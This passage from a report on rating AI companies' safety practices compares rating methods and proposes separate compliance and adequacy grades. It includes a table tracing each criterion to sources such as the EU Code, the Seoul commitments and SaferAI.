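| Expert judgement with guidance as background, as in the Future of Life Institute's index | Reviewers can respond to new risks | Readers can't tell how much the guidance affected a grade |
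| The rater's own detailed criteria, as at SaferAI | Companies can see what to improve | Companies can dispute the criteria and weights |
| Separate marks for compliance and adequacy | Readers can distinguish a broken promise from a difference of opinion | It takes more work, and companies may advertise only the better mark |

The last weakness is serious, because a company would probably advertise an A for compliance and leave out a D for adequacy. A rater could discourage this by always printing both grades together, for example as "compliance A, adequacy D", and by allowing companies to use its name only if they quote both.

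The rater should also state where each criterion comes from. This matters most for requirements that drafters removed, because the rater can then keep a useful one without implying that it is still in force.

| Criterion | Origin | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what part outsiders play, if any | Seoul commitments, paragraph VIII | Compliance |
| Have outsiders evaluate the model before release | EU Code, with two exceptions | Compliance |
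| Test safeguards in the major European languages | Adapted from the third draft of the EU Code; the chairs removed the language clause | Adequacy |
| Let outside evaluators report without interference | SaferAI; the UK paper has a milder version | Adequacy |
| Make a safety case before a training run | OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 | Adequacy |

The origin column would also show when a company is marked against a standard it never accepted. Meta did not sign the EU Code, so the rater should enter "not signed" instead of zero for its compliance on external evaluation. The rater could still lower Meta's adequacy mark for the absence of good external testing.

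Different people could give the compliance and adequacy marks. Two trained scorers could check most of the compliance criteria from public documents and publish their reasons, as SaferAI does. A larger panel of experts could judge adequacy using something like Alaga and colleagues' rubric, and report how much its members disagreed. If a government later required safety cases before training, the rater would move that criterion to the compliance mark, and the panel could concentrate on how good the safety cases were.
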